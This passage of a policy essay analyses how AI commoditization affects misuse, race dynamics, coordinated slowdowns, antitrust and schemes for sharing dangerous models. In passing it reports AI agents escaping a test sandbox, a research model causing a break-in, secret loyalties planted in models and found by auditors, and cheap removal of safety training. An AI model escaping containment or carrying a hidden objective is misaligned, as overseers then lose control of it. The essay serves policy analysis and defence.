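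The six-month lag could solve this, since tests on closed models would reveal the danger before any attack. But someone has to act on the tests, and Alexander's view of politics leads him to expect that nobody will. Events in 2026 suggest this is too pessimistic. The US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 within three days of its release, without waiting for a disaster. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools for finding flaws, according to AsiaOne. However, the Fable order also shows that governments may act early on thin evidence.

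Alexander's argument is fairly strong for hacking, where attacks are frequent, visible and usually survivable. For biological weapons, it depends on AI improving slowly enough for a small attack to come before a large one. Forecasts that AI will speed up its own development make that less certain.

### Whom withholding a model delays

Daniel Commey built a mathematical model of how a laboratory decides whether and how to release a new AI system that could be used for attack or defence. The laboratory can keep the system closed, give selected defenders access before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none.

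Three groups want the model. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal it, distil it or find a foreign equivalent. Defenders can also look for an equivalent, but many lack the money or are unwilling to break the rules. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Publishing the model raises that chance to 100%, an increase of e^(−λt).

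Commey assumes for illustration that λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, 0.70 for defenders and close to zero for opportunists. The first two values mean average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The last column below extends the example to a case where a rival laboratory publishes an equivalent model after six months on average, which adds 2 to every group's λ.

| Group | Chance of a substitute within a year if the laboratory withholds | Added by publishing, no rival | Added by publishing, rival likely |
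|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points | 5 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points | 7 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0% | 100 points | 14 points |

Without a rival, withholding a model delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers, which is the result Commey emphasises, but it delays opportunists most. When a rival is likely to publish anyway, one laboratory's decision makes much less difference to anyone a year later. Withholding then mainly causes a delay of months, which is still longest for opportunists.

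Those months help only if defenders use them. In Commey's model, a head start works when the selected defenders install their protection before attackers find a substitute and before publication. If defenders need about five months on average and attackers about 13, a six-month head start works 60% of the time and a year-long one 70%. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, a year-long head start works only 11% of the time. The lag AISI measured gives a similar head start, but only to defenders who can use the best closed models.

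Commey compares the four choices by setting the benefits of access against the harm from attacks and a penalty for being unable to recall the weights. With the illustrative numbers, a head start of 1.7 years followed by publication does best, narrowly ahead of publishing at once with safeguards. Safeguards help even though experts can remove them, because they deter some casual misuse. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards came first in 44%, a head start in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18% and publishing with few safeguards in 7%.

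These percentages depend on the range of assumptions Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Keeping the model closed won 32% of the time with a wider range and 8% with a narrower one. The assumed harm from opportunists matters most. Staying closed won 2.5% of the time in the quarter of cases where that harm was lowest, and 38% in the quarter where it was highest. The assumed benefits of openness matter almost as much, and Commey always ranked the open choices above the closed one on benefits. How much defenders achieve by working independently also matters. Commey acknowledges that nobody has measured these quantities.

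The model also treats a substitute as either good enough or useless. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the Hugging Face break-in, but Kimi K3 could not do what the best closed models did with flaws in Chrome. A laboratory therefore delays almost nobody by withholding an ordinary model, but it may delay even well-funded attackers by months if it withholds the best hacking model.

Commey's framework favours publishing a model when the threat is hacking, perhaps after giving defenders a head start, because many independent defenders can each repair their own systems. For biological weapons, it favours keeping the model closed, because defenders achieve much less with it and a single opportunist could do enormous harm.

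### When more holders make a seizure of power harder

Others can stop a group that relies on an exclusive capability if they get a similar model, enough compute to use it, and a working defence. Such a defence exists against hacking, because organisations can repair their own systems. The army, the courts, the opposition and the electricity companies use different software, so each one that gets a model can protect systems that the others would miss.

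When one capable opponent is enough to expose or block a plot, adding more holders soon makes little difference. For example, if each holder independently has a 50% chance of being able and willing to resist, the chance that at least one of ten will resist is 99.9%. Going from ten holders to 100,000 can add at most a tenth of a percentage point.

The danger from misuse keeps growing as the number of holders rises. Suppose each holder has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of using the model to attempt a mass killing. With ten holders, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is 0.1%. With 100,000, it is more than 99.99%. If the ten were carefully chosen, they would probably be less dangerous than average, which would make the difference larger.

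Wide possession of capable models therefore protects people best when defence takes few resources, must be carried out in many places, and works even against attackers with the same model. It mostly adds attackers when a single successful attack can kill thousands and other holders can't prevent it. It also does little against a ruler who can replace disobedient soldiers with machines or who has far more compute than anyone else.

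## Competition, safety spending and the ability to slow down

A powerful model can do great harm without anyone misusing it, if its developer trains or tests it carelessly. For example, OpenAI traced the July break-in at Hugging Face mainly to a research model it was testing. Commoditization could make such accidents more or less likely, because it changes how much developers can spend on safety and whether they can slow down when they want to.

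### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

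A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 know nothing about either team's capability, and both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to the team, so it gains 0.008. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point if the team wins, which happens half the time, so it loses 0.005. The team comes out ahead by cutting, and the other team has the same reason to cut. They stop at 0.5, where the gain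 and the loss from another cut of 0.01 would both be 0.005, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

With five teams, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount, but each team wins only a fifth of the time, so the expected loss from the cut is just 0.002. The teams keep cutting until their safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With n teams, the safety level is µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

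Close rivals are dangerous when everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can choose a level of 0.6. The second team could catch up only by dropping its own safety to zero, which would make a disaster certain if it won. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a level of 0.1. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

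| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capabilities. Published benchmark scores show developers how close their rivals are, so they could make a race more dangerous.

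More teams can also make a race safer, but only if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

### How commoditization changes the race

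Open weights and distillation bring more teams close to the frontier and shorten the leader's lead, both of which usually raise the risk in this model. But a developer that can sell an equivalent model four months later loses less when a rival builds one first, so e falls. When teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', a fall in e from 1 to 0.4 offsets an increase from two teams to five. If e falls to 0.2 instead, the risk disappears.

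Enmity probably won't fall that far for the most powerful systems. A price war reduces what a developer can earn by selling a model, but not what a company or government can do with one it keeps for itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and lower prices would not change that view.

Several of the model's assumptions may fail. It assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but any developer can have an accident, so extra teams may be more dangerous than the formulas imply. It also treats all safety work as a delay, although some of it pays for itself because customers avoid an agent that deletes their files. Finally, the model's race happens once and without warnings, while real developers do get warnings and sometimes act on them. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI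 was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what makes a race more dangerous than for estimating the danger of the real one.

### Profit and safety work

Many people worry that price wars leave developers less money for safety work, which customers rarely see and so rarely pay for. The opposite worry is that high margins fund larger training runs and bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Both can be true, because a developer with less money has to cut research on safety, capabilities or both.

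Suppose a developer has a $10 billion research budget and spends 10% of it on safety. If a price war halves the budget and the split stays the same, safety spending falls from $1 billion to $500 million, and capability spending falls from $9 billion to $4.5 billion. The developer does less safety work but has more time to do it, because capabilities advance more slowly. But a developer afraid of falling behind might instead spend $4.9 billion on capabilities and only $100 million on safety.

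There are no good public figures for comparing developers' safety budgets, so the best evidence is what they do. Anthropic, with its high margins, has sped up its research, but it has also spent some of its resources on caution. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists the steps it announced in November:

- It moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following.
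- It postponed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make later ones more capable.

Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company could drop them. A company with thin margins would have found them harder to afford, and a company with close rivals risks more by delaying. Six weeks is about 12% of a one-year lead but 35% of a four-month lead. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. However, one morning's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a longer delay.

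Amodei thinks competition can also make developers more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect on recruitment but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doubts they are worth a faster race.

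Commoditization would probably weaken this kind of competition. Researchers could still choose an employer for its principles, but customers who buy whichever equivalent model is cheapest give developers little reason to match a rival's caution.

### Agreeing to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI which automates AI research could advance faster than anyone can understand or control it, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, such as ways to check that others are complying, but did not ask for a pause itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed.

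On September 12, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and argued that developers must slow down. He wanted outside evaluators to work within every frontier company, companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and democracies then to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within hours.

An agreement to slow down is easier to reach and check when there are few developers. If each of four companies has a 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all four do is 81%. With 20 companies, it is 36%. Evaluators could work inside four companies fairly easily, but a commoditized market might have dozens, some of them hard to find.

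A joint pause on developing new models is much the same agreement that a cartel would want. Anthropic spends far more on developing models than on serving customers. It can't stop this spending alone, because its customers would leave for newer models. If its rivals stopped too, it could keep its customers and save the money. A joint pause would give a few companies control over when everyone else gets better AI, even if they agreed to it for good reasons.

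### The lawsuit and the antitrust exemption

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence includes the executives' replies to Amodei's essay and the employees' letter. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

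The plaintiffs accept that each company is free to slow down on its own, and that companies may ask for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. They object to a private agreement among companies. To win, they will have to prove that the companies made one, and several executives' praise for the same essay may not be enough. They may also struggle to show that any company had slowed down by then, since METR found that Anthropic was speeding up.

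Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators tried to put an exemption into law. But Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

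Critics also question the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But a company could sincerely want both, because it might want permission to cooperate until Congress passes a law.

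The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are already updating their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). Warning a rival about a dangerous flaw should be easy to defend because it keeps no product from customers, but an agreement to delay better models is much harder to defend.

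### A speed limit set by law

A law could slow every company without an agreement between them. Amodei's November proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, and admit outside evaluators. The government or licensed auditors would test models and could block releases and internal training, including when a model's safety had not kept up with its capabilities. Companies would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

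That wait would last 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted voluntarily. The difference suggests how much competition limits even a company that wants to go slower. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In September, Sacks had told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for permission, as Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29*. Companies that slowed down together could face more lawsuits like the subscribers', while a company that did so alone would risk losing customers to the others.

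Some of Trump's opponents share Sacks's suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

The charge of regulatory capture is partly fair. Audits and evaluators would cost a newcomer a larger share of its revenue, and the exemption for smaller companies would end just as they became serious rivals. But Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company seeking protection from regulation would normally want the opposite. The plan would also give more gatekeeping power to a government that had forced Fable 5 off the market in June on disputed evidence.

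The politics may soon change. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have called for AI legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump could still veto a bill.

### Developers outside the agreement

Suppose the leading American companies stopped improving their models for six months while Chinese open-weight developers, four months behind, continued at the same pace. The Chinese developers would catch up after four months and be two months ahead by the end. Customers could then switch to their models, so a pause used as cover for a cartel would soon stop being profitable. A pause made sincerely for safety would fail in the same way, and the weights of the most capable models would be public and impossible to recall.

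Outsiders might catch up more slowly than this. They learn partly by distilling American models, so they would make less progress if no better ones appeared. A 60- to 90-day wait would also set the leaders back less than a full pause of that length, because their other research could continue. Still, fear of being overtaken would pressure every company to leave the agreement early.

American law could bind open-weight developers in the United States but not in China. Amodei therefore wants talks with China and tighter controls on chip exports. Anthropic argues that democracies' substantial lead in compute gives them a strong position. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful, but fewer developers would have frontier models.

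## Spreading power without releasing every model

When only a few developers are at the frontier, they can slow down more easily, but each also has more power. Several proposals would spread that power while still letting someone monitor or withdraw a model.

Suppose a start-up trains a model that finds and exploits software flaws as well as the best closed model does. If the start-up publishes the weights, a hospital can search its own systems for flaws, but a gang planning to extort the hospital can search them too. If the start-up keeps the model secret, its executives can search anyone's systems without outsiders knowing. The start-up has several options between these two.

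### The coup report's remedies

In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommends that no single group have exclusive access to a dangerous capability. How widely a developer should share a capability depends on what it does. Strategic advice should normally be available to everyone, while weapons design should stay under the supervision of several government bodies. Employees and auditors should have access to AI that can do AI research, so that they can detect any secret loyalty someone builds into a model. Hacking ability should go first to people who secure critical systems, especially in AI companies and the armed forces.

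The Toronto start-up would therefore give its model to the army's security staff, other AI developers and independent testers. If its executives later tried to take over the army's drones, the army could already have used the same model to find and repair the drones' flaws. Sharing the model weakens the advantage of having it exclusively, without giving it to the gang. But the start-up can still set its price and turn customers away.

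Some chosen defenders might exploit the flaws they find instead of reporting them. Forethought suggests that several people, or another AI system, watch each defender's work until the flaw is fixed. It would also exclude the developer's executives from defensive work, because they are well placed to insert a secret loyalty.

An army that adopts the model needs to know whether the model already has such a loyalty. Forethought wants outside auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. It cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which auditors who could only question a model missed its hidden objective, while auditors with access to the training data found it. The developer should also calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and store it in several places, so anyone can later check for tampering.

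Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several independent providers, so that one hidden loyalty can't spread to every weapon. Commoditization makes this easier because governments can choose among equally good models. But buying from three contractors gives little protection if all three build on the Toronto model.

Buying from several providers can undermine another of Forethought's remedies, which is for developers to write limits on government use into their contracts. Forethought recommends this because a government can't change a contract on its own. But a government with several equally good suppliers can drop the one that insists on such limits, so the limits are secure only if every supplier insists on them or a law imposes them.

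Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that they could still prevent some attempts because some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. This argument is more convincing for an executive who happens to have unmonitored access than for a head of state who has spent years weakening the courts.

### Defenders first

The start-up could also give chosen defenders a head start before releasing the model more widely. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

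Giving defenders early access does not reduce the developer's market power. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The listed price was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so the programming job that cost $10 with GPT-5.5 would have cost $45.

By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. The hospital could benefit from the partners' repairs without using Mythos itself.

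Finding flaws proved easier than fixing them. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the project had not yet reduced the risk of attacks enough. The company started offering free scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure.

Defenders also have little time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If the Toronto start-up published its weights in December, Glasswing's first partners would have had an eight-month head start, and most other defenders would have had much less or none. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 partners after its June expansion.

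Critics object that the developer decides who is protected. According to an April Reuters report described in Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026), JPMorgan had access to Mythos, and four other large American banks reportedly did too. Banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European bank with access. When the European Parliament discussed Mythos in May, Anthropic did not attend, citing short notice. One Dutch member called this "extremely worrying", according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*.

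OpenAI indirectly criticised Anthropic's approach, saying it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access". But on April 30, OpenAI limited its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026). The essay *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* argues that such a scheme is legitimate only if every frontier developer takes part. No single company would then decide who gets access, but a customer rejected by the whole group would have no other frontier developer to turn to.

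In October, Anthropic opened its newer Mythos models to applicants who meet published criteria. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access:

| Level | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals who do security work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations that test systems by attacking them | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
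| Specialized | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

The hospital's security team could apply for the first level. Published criteria make the choice less arbitrary, but Anthropic still writes them and judges the applications. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse, and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

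The top level also increases the US government's power, because Anthropic reviews applications for it with that government. A German company that wanted to test a power grid this way would need to satisfy a foreign government as well as a foreign supplier. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had already shown that the US government could cut off even trusted partners.

Restricted access can fail, too. The Next Web reports that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos soon after its limited launch. Anthropic can at least close an intruder's account, as long as the weights have not leaked.

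### Delayed and tiered release

Other proposals allow open weights but make their release depend on tests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests that a developer first make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model meets a defined standard. Public AI safety institutes would help set the standard. Most models could remain open. A model that crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to approved researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could use it in a sandbox without getting the weights.

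Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers. Anyone could download models for learning. Models for research and development would come with more identity checks and monitoring as they became more capable. Frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations, which could not download them. Four considerations determine the tier:

- **Capability:** how much compute the developer used for training, and how the model scores on general tests and on tests of dangerous skills.
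- **Autonomy:** how far it can act alone, on a scale from answering single requests to acquiring resources or changing its own deployment.
- **Consequences:** how much harm it could do in the field where people use it, such as aviation or biology.
- **Purpose and safety:** what the developer offers it for, and whether its safeguards survive attempts to remove them by retraining.

A model belongs in the highest tier that any of these indicates. The Toronto start-up could not get its model into the lowest tier by calling it a teaching tool, because the model's hacking scores would put it in the highest. Safeguards would not help much either. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200.

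Delaying a model's release helps only if defenders use the extra time, so the defences need to be tested as well as the model before release. One such test is whether the model can still break into up-to-date versions of widely used software.

Letting approved institutions download the weights weakens gatekeeping, because neither the developer nor its government can easily switch off the downloaded copies. But every extra copy increases the risk of a leak. If 100 institutions each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

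Whoever assigns the tiers could abuse that power. A closed developer would benefit if an open rival's model landed in the top tier, and a government might want to keep a useful model for itself. Toh and Jain would rather have independent bodies assign tiers than developers, and suggest an international organisation like the one that publishes internet standards. But internet companies follow those standards so that their products work together, and a developer whose model landed in a restrictive tier would have no such reason to comply.

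### Equal treatment of customers

A developer that hosts its own model can also favour some customers over others. Suppose the Toronto start-up sells a security scanner and lets rival scanner companies use the same model through its API. It could charge them a fair price but give them slower answers or withhold the newest version. Anthropic has a similar mix of interests because it sells a code scanner called Claude Security, and Glasswing's launch partners include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell their own security products.

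*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes three duties for powerful providers. A provider would have to give comparable customers the same quality of service as its own products. If its model chooses tools or services for users, the provider would have to keep records showing whether business deals influenced the choice. It would also have to offer comparable customers non-discriminatory terms, with a quick way to settle disputes.

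An auditor could check the first duty by sending similar requests through the start-up's scanner and a rival's, from the same region and on the same terms. Suppose 95% of the start-up's requests finish within 2 seconds, while 95% of the rival's finish within 2.4 seconds. The gap is 20%, above the 15% that Besanson and Celani give as an example threshold. If the gap lasted for a week without a documented reason, the auditor would investigate.

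Duties to treat customers equally weaken gatekeeping and make it harder for a developer to extend its market power into applications. They don't affect an exclusive capability, because a developer that keeps a model for itself has no customers.

The duties also might not protect the Toronto start-up. Besanson and Celani would impose them only on a provider that competes with its customers and is hard for them to replace. Companies that can switch to an equally good model need less protection from any one provider. But if every provider refuses the same customer, perhaps on a government's order, the duties don't help.

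A provider can plausibly cite safety as an excuse for unequal service, as Besanson and Celani recognise. The start-up might refuse to serve a small security company because it can't verify who owns the company, or because the company makes a better scanner. Measuring response times would not reveal the true reason, so someone outside the start-up would have to review the refusal, including any confidential evidence of misuse.

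### Public compute and competition for chips

The hospital and the small security company also need chips to run the model, and governments can provide some. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. At the end of that year, Google owned more than 900 times as much compute. If the Toronto model needed 64 chips, as Kimi K3 does, Isambard-AI could run 85 copies and Google could run about 78,000.

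In 2025, the European Union announced a larger plan, a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. All five together would have about 500,000 chips, a tenth of the number of H100-equivalents Google had in 2025, though newer chips are faster than H100s. Four American hyperscalers planned to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 alone. In 2024, the United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, but Nvidia and Microsoft provide some of that time.

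Public compute on this scale can't compete with a hyperscaler's, but it can handle useful tasks that need a fixed amount of computing. Universities could use it to search models for hidden loyalties, and a health service could check the software its hospitals share. Cloud companies would have less control over these users' access to compute, but the government that owns the machines would gain such control. It could refuse access to its critics or take over the chips for surveillance.

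Competition policy could reduce the market power of private suppliers. Corrigan lists more competition among compute providers as the first of three policy goals and draws on AT&T's history. A 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents for free and kept it out of other industries. Economists found that the settlement raised follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by 15%. Free patents would help less in chipmaking today, because a newcomer would still need a factory, ASML's machines and years of experience.

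Governments can act much sooner to make changing cloud providers easier. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans the fees that cloud providers charge customers for switching. If several providers offered the Toronto model, its users could move to a cheaper provider more easily. The law doesn't increase the supply of chips, so it helps less when every provider is at capacity.

Competition in chips can conflict with the coup report's remedies. Forethought suggests discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips, so that no organisation controls too many layers. But Google's chips are among the main competitors to Nvidia's, so stopping Google from designing them would reduce Google's power and increase Nvidia's.

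### Where the arrangements conflict

| Arrangement | Power it weakens most | Main risk it leaves | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared access, audits and several suppliers | Exclusive capability | A leader removes the safeguards | Officials and defenders with access |
| Defenders first | Exclusive capability | Organisations left out stay vulnerable | The developer or its government |
| Tiered open release | Gatekeeping | Someone leaks the weights | Whoever assigns the tiers |
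| Equal treatment | Gatekeeping and market power | The developer keeps its best model for itself | A provider that uses safety as an excuse |
| Public compute and competition policy | Market power and gatekeeping in compute | Hyperscalers still own far more chips | The government that owns or allocates the chips |

None of these arrangements does much to limit a government's power over the companies in its territory, and several add to it. Spreading developers and data centres across countries would help more. The US government could not directly order a Canadian start-up to switch off a model running in Bristol, although it could pressure the American companies that supply the chips.

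Early access for defenders deliberately favours some customers, which conflicts with equal treatment unless every hospital that meets the same security conditions gets the same access. The start-up should not be the only judge of those conditions, especially if it competes with some of the applicants.

The ability to withdraw a model is harder to reconcile with protection from gatekeepers, because the start-up can cut off the gang only if it can also cut off the hospital. One compromise is to require a second body, such as a court, to approve each withdrawal. If the two decide independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing to cut off the hospital, there is a 1% chance that both will agree. But if each has a 90% chance of acting against the gang in time, there is only an 81% chance that both will. For hacking, where an hour's delay can matter, the start-up could suspend an account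 at once and the court could review the decision within days.

Cheaper compute creates a similar conflict. It would let more hospitals run the Toronto model, but also more gangs if the weights leaked. A government that relies on the cost of chips to limit misuse has a reason not to make chips cheaper.

A developer can choose defenders within weeks, but a government needs years to build a data centre or pass a competition law. If another developer published an equally capable model in the meantime, limiting access to the Toronto model would no longer stop the gang, but audits, public compute and help with repairs would still be useful.
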